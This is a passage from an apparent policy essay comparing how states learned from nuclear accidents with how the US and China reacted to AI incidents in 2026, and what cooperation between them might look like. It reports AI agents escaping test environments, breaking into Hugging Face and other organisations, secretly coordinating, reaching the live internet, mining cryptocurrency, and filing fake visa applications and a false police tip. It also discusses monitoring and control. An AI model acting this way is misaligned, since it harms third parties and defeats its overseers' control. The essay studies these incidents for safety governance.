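Whether an accident could be hidden made a great difference. The Leningrad accident of 1975 pointed to the same weaknesses as Chernobyl, but the industry could keep it quiet. At the 1986 Politburo session, the energy minister pointed out that foreigners had already modelled the Chernobyl accident, and asked whether the delegation should lie to the IAEA. Gorbachev argued for openness partly because the West knew the facts anyway.

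The explanation matters because it determines how much an accident should change anyone's mind. To use invented numbers, suppose a Soviet official in 1985 was 95% sure that an RBMK's yearly risk of disaster was one in 10,000, and thought there was a 5% chance that it was one in 100. Over 100 years of operation, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 1% at the lower risk and 63% at the higher. After Chernobyl, the official should have been only about 23% sure of the lower figure. But an official who thought the crew reckless enough to wreck any reactor would learn nothing about the design from the explosion, and would stay 95% sure. An industry under suspicion might therefore prefer to blame the crew.

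Leaders also need a reason to accept the unwelcome explanation. After Three Mile Island, the American industry knew that another such accident could put it out of business, so it had a strong reason to find the real weaknesses. Gorbachev wanted to restore trust in Soviet technology and could blame ministries that had escaped the party's control. Even so, the Soviet delegation to Vienna kept quiet about the rods. Steinberg can only guess that the responsible ministry persuaded the government to protect the industry's reputation.

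Cooperation didn't require a correct explanation of the accident. States adopted the two treaties, and operators founded their association, when the official explanation was still mainly crew error. A government that blames human error can readily agree to report accidents, but it is less likely to accept limits on a design it still thinks is sound.

### Objections

These accidents are famous partly because nobody could hide them, so a list of them makes learning look more common than it is. In the 1950s an accident at a Soviet plant near Kyshtym contaminated a large region and several rivers, yet the Soviet Union remained careless with nuclear waste. Democracies kept secrets too. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia's 'Three Mile Island'?* reports that Tony Benn, the British minister responsible for nuclear energy, learned about radioactive leaks at the Windscale plant from the news.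 Researchers can't count all the quiet accidents, but probably only a small share of them corrected anyone's confidence.

Politics could also explain much of the cooperation after Chernobyl. Gorbachev had come to power in 1985 and wanted better relations with the West. Steinberg's investigation would have been hard to imagine a decade earlier, and the truth about Sverdlovsk came out only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. But improving East–West relations can't fully explain the treaties of 1986. Western governments had themselves been cautious about a bigger international role in 1979, and the IAEA had already had the same two proposals for years. Then, within weeks of the explosion, governments across Europe measured radiation from another country's reactor on their own soil. The accident probably created the demand for the treaties, and Gorbachev's reforms made it easier for Moscow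 to agree to them.

The most serious difficulty for AI is that countries learned from these accidents because they survived them. Even after Chernobyl, the Soviet Union had other reactors to repair and engineers to repair them. If a very capable AI system permanently escaped control, its developers might not get that chance. They would have to learn from smaller failures beforehand, as the Soviet industry could have learned from Leningrad and Ignalina, but small failures are the easiest to hide or to blame on a careless employee. Three Mile Island is the encouraging exception, because it hurt nobody and still changed how Americans ran their reactors. Those changes came in full public view, after investigators from outside the industry had looked beyond the operators' mistakes.

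## The AI accidents of 2026 and how each side read them

Like Three Mile Island, the AI accidents of 2026 did limited damage and became public fairly quickly. They are a direct test of whether small failures lower a country's confidence in its own laboratories or only give its rival something to criticise.

| When it came out | Developer | What its models did |
|---|---|---|
| March | Developers affiliated with Alibaba | Connected to an outside server without permission and tried to mine cryptocurrency |
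| July 21 | OpenAI | Broke into another company's systems during a test |
| July 30 | Anthropic | Broke into the systems of three organisations during tests |
| September 25 | OpenAI | Went beyond their instructions while searching US government websites |
| Late September | OpenAI | Reached the live internet during training |
| October 9 | Anthropic | Submitted visa applications and a false tip to the police |

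### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident", in which its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could attack computers, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models got out of their isolated test environment and searched for the answers to the test, which they inferred Hugging Face might have.

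OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a review published on August 26, describes AI agents that attacked a real company without being told to. The agents were supposed to work separately but found ways to communicate and divide up the work. Some recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part, while others had doubts but carried on.

For about a week, OpenAI had in practice lost control of these agents because it didn't know what they were doing. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI system had attacked it, but it didn't know whose system it was. OpenAI received its own alert on July 19 and linked it to the attack the next day. The loss of control was temporary because OpenAI's staff could stop the tests once they understood what was happening. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

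Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in late May a team at OpenAI noticed agents communicating and using the internet when they shouldn't have been able to. The leaders who dealt with a related fault in early July did not grasp what the May finding meant, and the tests resumed. Warnings can evidently get lost inside an AI laboratory too, although nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone toned this one down.

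### The Chinese "rescue"

Hugging Face had detected the attack through its own monitoring. It then tried to use leading commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the agents had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. Staff instead ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

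Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, told this as a rescue story in *美AI测试失控 中国模型如何“救场”* (2026), or "How a Chinese model 'saved the day' when an American AI test went out of control". It reported that the analysis with GLM-5.2 finally resolved the crisis. Hugging Face never claimed that. It used GLM-5.2 to understand the attack, which it ended by closing the security hole, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing stolen credentials.

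Others exaggerated the model's role too. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, by Wei (2026), a former correspondent for China Central Television, overstates it in the headline but describes it more accurately in the text. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had used the Chinese model to detect the attack, which also goes beyond what the company wrote. Fortune published before anyone outside OpenAI knew that American models were responsible, so its mistake came from the appeal of a good story rather than from national rivalry.

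Xinhua also reported that OpenAI had "admitted" its models went out of control. OpenAI's July 21 disclosure doesn't use that phrase. Xinhua's wording was harsher than its source but not unreasonable, since by late August OpenAI was itself writing about the possibility of "loss-of-control incidents".

The rescue is poor evidence that Chinese developers control their AI better. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it analysed the attack without refusing. CAISI's exploit tests suggest it might have been just as helpful to the attacker. Hugging Face warned against treating its experience as an argument against safeguards. The episode also does not show whether Z.ai could have kept a model as capable as OpenAI's inside a test.

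Wei's more modest point is stronger. An American company in trouble got help from a Chinese open model after Washington had spent months describing such models as a security threat.

### A natural result of growing capability

State television gave a different explanation. In an interview for CCTV News' *OpenAI承认其模型失控 专家：AI安全治理迫在眉睫* (2026), Liu Xingliang, who studies the digital economy at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, considered the escape a natural result of more capable models. Liu compared AI to a very clever and determined employee who is given a goal and finds a way round every obstacle without waiting for instructions. Liu wanted companies to treat safety as equal in importance to capability, called for stricter testing and international cooperation, and praised OpenAI and Hugging Face for investigating together.

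Liu could have blamed capitalism, as Aleksandrov did after Three Mile Island, but didn't. If growing capability causes such accidents, Chinese laboratories should expect them as their models improve, though Liu left viewers to draw that conclusion.

Xinhua's commentary *从一次“救场”看AI安全治理之道* (2026), published three days later, came closer to drawing it. The commentary said that safety never comes automatically with a technological lead, and that no country can stay safe alone. The first remark is an obvious criticism of the Americans, but it is also a warning to any country that hopes to overtake them. Xinhua also drew a more convenient lesson, that no single technical approach should set the standards for everyone. Chinese developers of open models would benefit if governments accepted it.

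Some American experts agreed with Liu about the cause. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, which tests AI models, said the incident suggested that "we don't know how to reliably control these models". He expects the problem to get harder as models learn to hide what they do. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University thought developers should treat test environments like laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. Neither expert blamed anything specific to OpenAI or America.

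Chinese commentary had become harsher by August, when Yuyuan Tantian complained of the "distorted direction" of American models. That complaint blames American choices, so a Chinese official who accepts it has no reason to worry about Chinese laboratories, unlike one who accepts Liu's explanation.

### The Alibaba case

The accident reported in March matters because it happened on the Chinese side. The news agency AFP gave it one sentence in an article on OpenAI's accident, which ChinaTechNews republished as *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026). Developers affiliated with Alibaba had found one of their models trying to mine cryptocurrency on its own initiative. AFP's other example was Anthropic's Mythos model, which was supposed to be cut off from the internet but in April emailed the head of model safety to say that it was online. AFP used the two cases to show that OpenAI's accident was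 not an isolated failure, and didn't suggest that Chinese developers were especially careless.

Neither of Xinhua's articles on the Hugging Face incident mentions Alibaba, nor does CCTV's interview. Someone who relied on these three pieces would not learn that a Chinese model had misbehaved in a broadly similar way four months earlier, though journalists writing about an American accident don't have to list Chinese ones.

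That omission could affect what a reader thinks caused the accident. Suppose a Chinese official thinks two explanations of the Hugging Face incident are equally likely: such accidents come with capable AI anywhere, or American companies are careless. If an American accident is just as likely under either explanation, news of one doesn't help the official choose between them. Now suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of accidents in both countries within a year is 60% if capability is the cause and 15% if American carelessness is. An official who also knew about the Alibaba incident should then be 80% sure that capability is to blame.

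An American official could make the same calculation with the countries reversed. The official could not tell from the Alibaba story alone whether Chinese developers are careless, but could tell by also considering the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What the developers changed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, its closest competitor, to check its own records. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity tests and found that three of its models had broken into real systems.

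In July, Anthropic said that a misunderstanding with a testing partner, a human mistake, had left the tests connected to the internet. In a later assessment, it also found faults in the models, which were willing to do harm for a narrow task and tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet. The company considered these cases more serious than the ones it had reported before. It made this correction in about two months, while international experts took six years to make a similar one after Chernobyl.

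Both companies also allowed outside reviews. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's models had behaved and published their own findings. METR agreed to spend at least eight weeks examining Anthropic's incidents.

Anthropic was slower to conclude that it should change its pace. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said in August it didn't need to slow down. Less than four weeks later, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, though the OpenAI accident was only one of his reasons.

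OpenAI had already stopped some of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and promised not to charge customers for it. Fortune (2026) describes a new rule under which staff who receive an alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they must pause the training run or test.

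These measures took OpenAI time and money, which makes them better evidence of lost confidence than an apology. But OpenAI said it strengthened its safeguards because of both the accident and the capabilities of its next model, Astra, so it might have introduced some of the measures even without the accident.

OpenAI concluded in its August review that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This part of the review was reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI knew how to control the models but had failed to switch the controls on.

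That became harder to believe on September 20, when an agent that should have seen only a stored copy of the web reached the live internet during training. OpenAI had already spent weeks tightening its defences. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet." OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from September 20 to October 1.

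OpenAI's report attributes the pause to what happened on September 20. Many readers will have connected it instead to incidents from the summer, when OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions on several government websites, because OpenAI disclosed those incidents on September 25 and announced the pause hours later. The headline of Condon (2026), *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, also links the two. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge, which suggests that the company is not sure of its controls.

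OpenAI also became more open to outside limits. In September it promised to argue for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, even if that held back its models. This is consistent with the objection's claim that confidence is the obstacle, since a developer that trusts itself less should be readier to accept shared rules.

But other motives could produce the same promise. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also hoped for a slowdown. He argued for "extreme caution" because AI was advancing quickly and might improve itself. Those reasons don't depend on the Hugging Face incident.

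In August, Anthropic described a new system that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test. The company had also searched its recent tests and found no case of a model breaking out of its own isolated environment to reach outside systems. In late September, it discovered that models had misbehaved in a different way, on ordinary websites. One model had written to the police about a homicide, pretending to have seen someone who matched a description. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the company as saying that these cases had "minimal real-world impact". *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless cut off live web access in its internal evaluations.

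### What Washington changed

Some American restrictions came too early for the July accident to have caused them. The Trump administration had already cited national security to block new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On July 23, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require a kill switch in the most powerful models. OpenAI's disclosure had come only two days earlier, so they had probably prepared the bill before it. The disclosure then brought the bill more attention.

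In early August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, and lawmakers criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

The clearest case of an accident changing policy came on October 9. Anthropic had told the government that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. The department processed none of them. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that supervises AI, responded by ordering all AI companies to report incidents at once and repair any harm. It called this "not optional" but named no penalties. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, note that the administration's rules had until then been voluntary, at least in name. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive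 sparks questions*, calls the order a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

Anthropic considered these incidents less severe than earlier ones involving its models, and they were milder than the break-in at Hugging Face. They may have provoked a stronger public response partly because the models had misused the government's own systems. Another reason, Curi and colleagues suggest, is that incidents were accumulating and Washington felt pressure to act.

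The officials' language suggests that they had lost trust in the companies more than in the technology. They accused Anthropic of "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems, a charge normally made against people, and warned all companies against late reports and failure to take responsibility. The same statement promised that America would lead the world in superintelligence. An official who blames a model's misbehavior on a badly run company can punish the company and go on believing that American AI is under control, much as Soviet officials could blame the crew at Chernobyl and keep trusting the reactor.

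Trump showed even less doubt. Just after agreeing with Xi to share information on AI dangers, he told reporters that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and so would not be "putting on brakes". That same week, OpenAI paused its most advanced work because the company could not be sure of containing it.

### Beijing and the public

The accidents are harder to connect with Chinese policy. China's regulator flagged loss-of-control risks in 2026 and ByteDance set up a safety department, but official guidance had already covered loss of control in September 2025. The timing alone doesn't show whether the regulator was reacting to OpenAI's accident, to Alibaba's, or simply to better models.

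On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The announcement drew 172 million views, according to Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. Mok names the Hugging Face break-in as the most notable of the earlier incidents. Public opinion is harder to measure than public attention, because people can read a post without believing it. Mok suspects that experts' personal estimates of the danger tend to reinforce opinions people already hold.

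Evan Hubinger's reply to Coxon also reached millions. He wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. This may have been news to the public, but Hubinger was already very worried in 2025.

To find out whether the accidents changed public opinion, researchers would need to ask similar people the same questions before and after July. They should also ask about American and Chinese laboratories separately, because someone could become much more afraid of AI and still think the other country's AI is worse.

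### Whose confidence fell

The companies that had the accidents lost the most confidence in themselves. OpenAI twice stopped work that it badly wanted to finish, and Anthropic kept finding new reasons for doubt in its searches. They lost absolute confidence, but Amodei's September essay shows that comparative confidence could survive that loss.

The American government became somewhat less confident that American companies would report problems. But it showed little public doubt that they could control their AI, and the president showed none.

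Critics in China used the accidents against American laboratories, and Global Times was still citing them in October to defend Chinese models. The critics could point to a long list of American failures and only one from Alibaba. This comparison is misleading because American companies test the most capable models aggressively and publish many of their own failures.

Chinese leaders may also have become less sure of their own laboratories if they believed Liu's account rather than Xinhua's more flattering rescue story. State media published both within a few hours of each other.

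## Whether confidence really prevents cooperation

The accidents of 2026 barely reduced Washington's public confidence in American AI. Yet in the same months the United States and China opened a dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Confidence in one's own laboratories evidently doesn't rule out all cooperation. In one respect it favours cooperation, because a government that thinks its rival is careless has a good reason to make the rival more careful.

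A government has more reason to help its rival with AI safety if it doubts the rival's engineers. The confident state in the earlier worked example saw a 12% risk in racing, mostly because its rival might win. Suppose it gave the rival a test method that cut the rival's risk of losing control by a quarter, from 40% to 30%. The overall risk it sees would fall to 10%. If the doubtful state, which put both sides' risk at 30%, gave its rival the same help, it would see the overall risk fall only to 28.5%.

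### How much self-doubt cooperation needs

Confidence becomes an obstacle when cooperation restrains the confident side. The forms of cooperation differ a good deal in this respect.

| Form of cooperation | What a government has to do | Doubt it needs about its own laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving warnings of the rival's accidents | Answer the telephone | None |
| Sharing test methods | Explain some of what its testers know | Almost none |
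| Reporting its own accidents | Accept that it may have some | A little |
| Admitting outside inspectors | Let strangers look for faults | Some, unless it expects to pass |
| Mutual limits on development | Slow down its own developers | A good deal, unless it is fairly sure the rival will comply |

The exception in the last row matters because good verification can partly make up for a state's lack of doubt about controlling its own AI. The confident state in the worked example would have signed an agreement to slow down if it had put the chance of cheating below about 22%.

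Warnings between rivals require a little more self-doubt than they seem to, because if each government expects only to receive them, neither prepares to send one. To warn Beijing that an American system is loose, someone in Washington has to know that it is and have the authority to say so. Even the developer may not know at first. In July, OpenAI took several days to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. A government that never expects to send a warning could agree to a channel and then have nothing useful to say on it.

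### The agreements of 2026

When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, their governments had not held official talks on AI for two years. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls this gap remarkable, given how fast the technology was moving. The presidents agreed to start a new dialogue. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that the two sides would also set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the strongest models. A government can support this kind of cooperation against misuse however much it trusts its own laboratories.

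Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York in September, just before Xi's state visit, and China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue had taken place. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the Americans proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. In his post about keeping AI as it was, Trump added that China took the same position and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Justice Department).

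Both governments then announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), added that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese ministry's English list uses "AI" throughout.

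Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The break-in at Hugging Face might not have qualified, since an American company's models had attacked another company based in America. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

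Bessent was more forthcoming in a speech in New York on November 10. He expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology. The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that he also wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", but warned against illusions about their differences. The plan to compare tests came closer to the problem of control than anything else American officials said about the talks that year.

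Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that Thursday, on the sidelines of a Pacific trade summit. The meeting lasted an hour, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and repeated that AI must stay under human control. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

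Back in Washington, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. In the same interview, which AsiaOne carried in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention the agreement.

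By the end of November, the two governments had agreed to talk, to warn each other and probably to compare test methods. They had announced no limits on development, no inspections, and no common standard that a model must meet before release. Much as the objection predicts, their agreements are roughly limited to steps a government can take without doubting its ability to control its own AI.

### Confidence, competition or distrust

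The pattern could have other causes, though. Limits on development also require a country to give up its lead and rely on its rival's honesty, so a government worried about either would have stopped short of them too.

Competition is the obstacle to cooperation with the best direct evidence. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Xi was in Washington partly to get the chip controls loosened. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thinks both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that it is very difficult for them to "take aggressive action together" because each has stressed how valuable AI is for global competition (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

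Competition doesn't explain every omission, since neither side would lose any of its lead by defining an incident. Distrust explains this one better, because a detailed accident report would reveal to a rival what a model can do and where its developer's defences are weak. Haste may explain it better still, since officials prepared the channel in the weeks around a state visit. Kratsios's objection to global governance is a separate reason, and he would presumably raise it even against a treaty among friendly countries.

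If comparative confidence were the main obstacle, a government convinced that the other side's laboratories were about to lose control of their AI should have asked for inspections or a promise to slow down. Neither government is known to have done so. Washington's public demands concerned copied models and chips, and Bessent called Chinese models dangerous because attackers were using them, not because they might escape control.

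The absolute level of a government's confidence is harder to rule out as an obstacle, because it affects how much risk the government will accept to keep its lead. A president who thought American laboratories had a one-in-three chance of losing control might care less about staying ahead. When Trump says he won't give up the lead, he also reveals that he thinks the danger at home is fairly small. He could think so because he trusts the laboratories or because he doubts that any AI can escape, and the diplomacy is consistent with either reason. Competition explains the gaps best, followed by distrust, but competition might have had less influence on a more worried government.

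### "AI safety in parallel"

In July 2026, between the first two summits, Sheehan proposed "AI safety in parallel" for governments that think roughly this way. Each country would make its own systems safer because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. The two would talk to share methods that make AI safer and to let each side see what the other is doing. Governments would handle the sensitive subjects, and experts could discuss the rest in unofficial meetings. If even discussing particular tests seemed too risky, officials could discuss their general approach to testing.

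The second purpose bears directly on comparative confidence, because Sheehan expects leaders who know nothing about the other side's precautions to assume that it has given up on safety in order to win. He wants them to find out how well the rival understands the technology and its risks, but doesn't ask them to trust its intentions. An American official might ask, for example, how Chinese testers deal with a model that recognises a test. "We attach great importance to safety" would be a worrying answer, whereas a long account of three methods that failed and one that partly works would suggest understanding because it would be hard to invent.

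Sheehan rules out bargaining. If Beijing offered to do more about safety in return for chips, he would want the United States to reject the offer, because he thinks a country that adopts safety measures as a concession will do the work half-heartedly. This is a sensible view of research, which needs people who want to find the faults. It is less convincing for a rule such as reporting incidents within a day, which a reluctant country could still follow. Without bargaining, the United States also has little to offer China in exchange for measures it doesn't already want to take.

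He also thinks Americans could learn from China's system of registering and testing models, without copying its restrictions on speech. A government sure that its side is the careful one will willingly share its own methods, but it may learn little from its rival, because that takes more modesty.

The approach requires almost no self-doubt, which makes it practical but limits what it can achieve. An American delegation might return from Beijing with a much better opinion of Chinese testers and the same opinion of American ones. Its confidence in America relative to China would have fallen, but if it still thought American laboratories were safe, it would be no more willing to accept limits at home.

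### Xiao Qian's proposal

Xiao's September 3 essay offers a longer, three-part agenda based on the categories of the International AI Safety Report, a survey by more than 100 experts. The two governments would begin with misuse by criminals and terrorists. They could agree on which kinds of infrastructure deserve protection and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber operations that use AI. Systemic problems, such as AI's effects on children and jobs, would be the easiest subject politically.

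Loss of control belongs in the remaining category, malfunctions of frontier systems. For such malfunctions, Xiao suggests a joint technical working group that meets regularly to compare test methods, expectations for testing before release, and ways to report incidents. Each government would also name emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, and these could later grow into a fuller crisis system. Xiao stresses an "expertise-authority gap" between companies and universities, which know most about the risks, and governments, which have the power to act in a crisis. A contact point in a ministry would be of little use unless someone at the laboratory was in touch with it.

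Xiao thinks the main obstacles are political rather than technical, and criticizes both governments. Washington asked to discuss shared risks while treating China's AI as a strategic threat. Beijing asked for serious technical talks but had not publicly said what it wanted from them, which left the agenda largely to the Americans. Xiao advised both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a round of dialogue, but Washington imposed some in November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

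The essay also gives a small example of why the two countries need to compare their accounts of AI accidents. Xiao writes that a Chinese model helped to contain OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, but Hugging Face says only that it used the model to analyse the attack. If even an expert who favours cooperation repeats the more flattering version, officials who read about the rival's accidents in their own country's press will probably have a less accurate picture.

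A colleague at the same Tsinghua centre, Sun Chenghao, hopes that talks about risk would turn the two countries from technological competitors into "co-risk bearers", a phrase that appears in the centre's report, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). But a government could accept this description and still believe that all the danger comes from the other side, just as someone who lives downstream from a badly built dam bears a risk without causing it.

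### Too weak, or too helpful

Some people in the industry want much more than a dialogue and a telephone line. On September 23 Amodei told the United Nations Security Council that no company or nation could manage AI alone. He proposed starting with agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to verify one another's commitments, followed by a worldwide alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with the alert system, without verification.

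A warning also comes after the accident, so it doesn't make an escape any less likely. If the escaped system is slow or clumsy, a day's notice could let the other country disconnect its power stations in time. If the system has already copied itself to thousands of machines, the warning may do no more than prevent a war over who is to blame, though that would still be valuable. Sheehan admits that safety in parallel may prove insufficient and that governments would then have to adapt quickly, but he doesn't say how they would know when to do so.

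The opposite criticism is that such steps help a rival. Bessent's view of the American lead implies that anything that narrows it makes Americans less safe, and a test for dangerous abilities can teach a developer how to produce them. This is a real drawback, but a confident state can work out how large it would have to be to outweigh the benefit. In the example above, the shared test method cut the rival's risk to 30%. Sharing it would still lower the overall risk unless it also raised the rival's chance of finishing first from 20% to more than 28%. Most test methods are unlikely to do that, though a few might. However, the calculation counts only accidents. An official who fears a Chinese victory as such will object to much smaller gains in speed, because of competition rather than confidence.

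Roytburg reports that Pakistan, a founding member of the AI organisation China launched in July, warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". If Washington fears that safety talks will speed up China's AI development and Beijing fears that they will slow it down, both will be suspicious of the same working group.

### Ways to correct the belief

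All these proposals assume that the two governments' beliefs about their own laboratories will stay roughly the same. Four kinds of evidence could change those beliefs, and they differ in what they would reveal and how many secrets they would put at risk.

Exchanges between scientists have the longest record. Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019, and have produced three reports on terminology. Xiao and colleagues describe similar meetings that cover loss of control, and in Xiao's experience many experts on both sides have the same concerns. Such meetings show each country how the other's specialists think, and they carry little risk because participants choose what to say. The history of the nuclear laboratories suggests that these meetings also build the trust engineers need before they can share anything complicated.

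But there is little sign that seven years of these talks have changed what presidents believe. Most people who attend already take the risks seriously, so a visitor could easily overestimate how worried people in the other country's laboratories are. Meetings have also become harder to arrange. Xiao says researchers fear for their future travel or their employers' reputations if they take part, and suggests meeting online or in third countries.

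Joint tests, in which American and Chinese teams examine the same models, would produce stronger evidence. The least risky version would use models whose weights are already public, since that would reveal no secrets about the models themselves. But the best open models are Chinese, so the test would mostly expose Chinese faults, while the leading American models, which are closed, would go unexamined. Beijing could reasonably ask to include an American model of similar strength, perhaps run on computers in a third country that neither side could copy it from. The test questions are sensitive too, since a developer who has seen them can train a model to pass.

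British and American government testers have already examined China's Kimi K3 together, so joint work between governments is feasible. But the two countries are allies, and they tested a rival's model without the rival taking part. In November, Bessent described an exchange of practices, which involves less cooperation than running the same test together.

A joint test might also show that one country really is better at controlling its AI. That country's comparative confidence would then rise, with good reason, and it might become even less willing to slow down. The testers should therefore report how often the best model failed as well as which one did best. If a government learns that its models tried to evade monitoring in one task out of 200, and the rival's in one out of 50, it can be proud of its lead but still has reason to be alarmed about its own models.

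Outside evaluators working inside the companies could see things that tests of a finished model don't show, such as how much of the agents' work anyone monitors, or whether an engineer's warning reaches the people in charge. They might find faults like OpenAI's missed warning in May. American companies have begun to allow this. METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's accident, and in November Anthropic gave outside evaluators access much like an employee's. To compare countries, the same evaluators would need similar access in Hangzhou or Beijing, and nothing the two governments announced in 2026 provides for that.

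This method puts the most secrets at risk. Someone who can check a company's safeguards will also learn about its training methods, unreleased models and security weaknesses. To limit this, evaluators from a country that both sides tolerate could work on the premises, take no copies, and report only on questions agreed beforehand. Governments might still refuse, as India did when Pakistan demanded a joint inquiry into a stray Indian missile. Nuclear plant operators in countries that are old rivals now review one another's reactors, but they founded their association only after the Chernobyl accident.

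Publishing forecasts would take less effort, and each country could begin alone. Before training a new model, a laboratory would state how likely it thinks various failures are, such as the model reaching the live internet without permission or switching off a monitor during its first six months. Afterwards, anyone could score the forecasts by squaring the difference between each stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score means a more accurate forecast.

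Suppose a laboratory gives ten such failures a 5% chance each, and three of them happen. Its average score is about 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time, or the 0.21 by answering 30%. If the failures were independent and 5% had been right, three or more would have happened only about once in 100 times, so ten questions can be enough to expose serious overestimation. To test for overplacement, forecasters in each country could answer the same questions about both countries' laboratories. Americans who expected one failure at home and four in China, and then saw three in each, would have evidence that they had underestimated the risk at home and overestimated it in China.

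Forecasts of this kind don't have to reveal how a model works, although readers may be able to guess from a question what the developer expects the model to be able to do. A company could keep sensitive forecasts sealed until after the model's release. There is a precedent in intelligence work, where Canadian analysts' forecasts have been scored.

The scores would depend on honest reporting, because a company could improve its record by not looking for failures. They would also depend on a shared definition of an incident, which the United States and China left out of their September agreement. Nobody can score a forecast of the most important event until it has happened.
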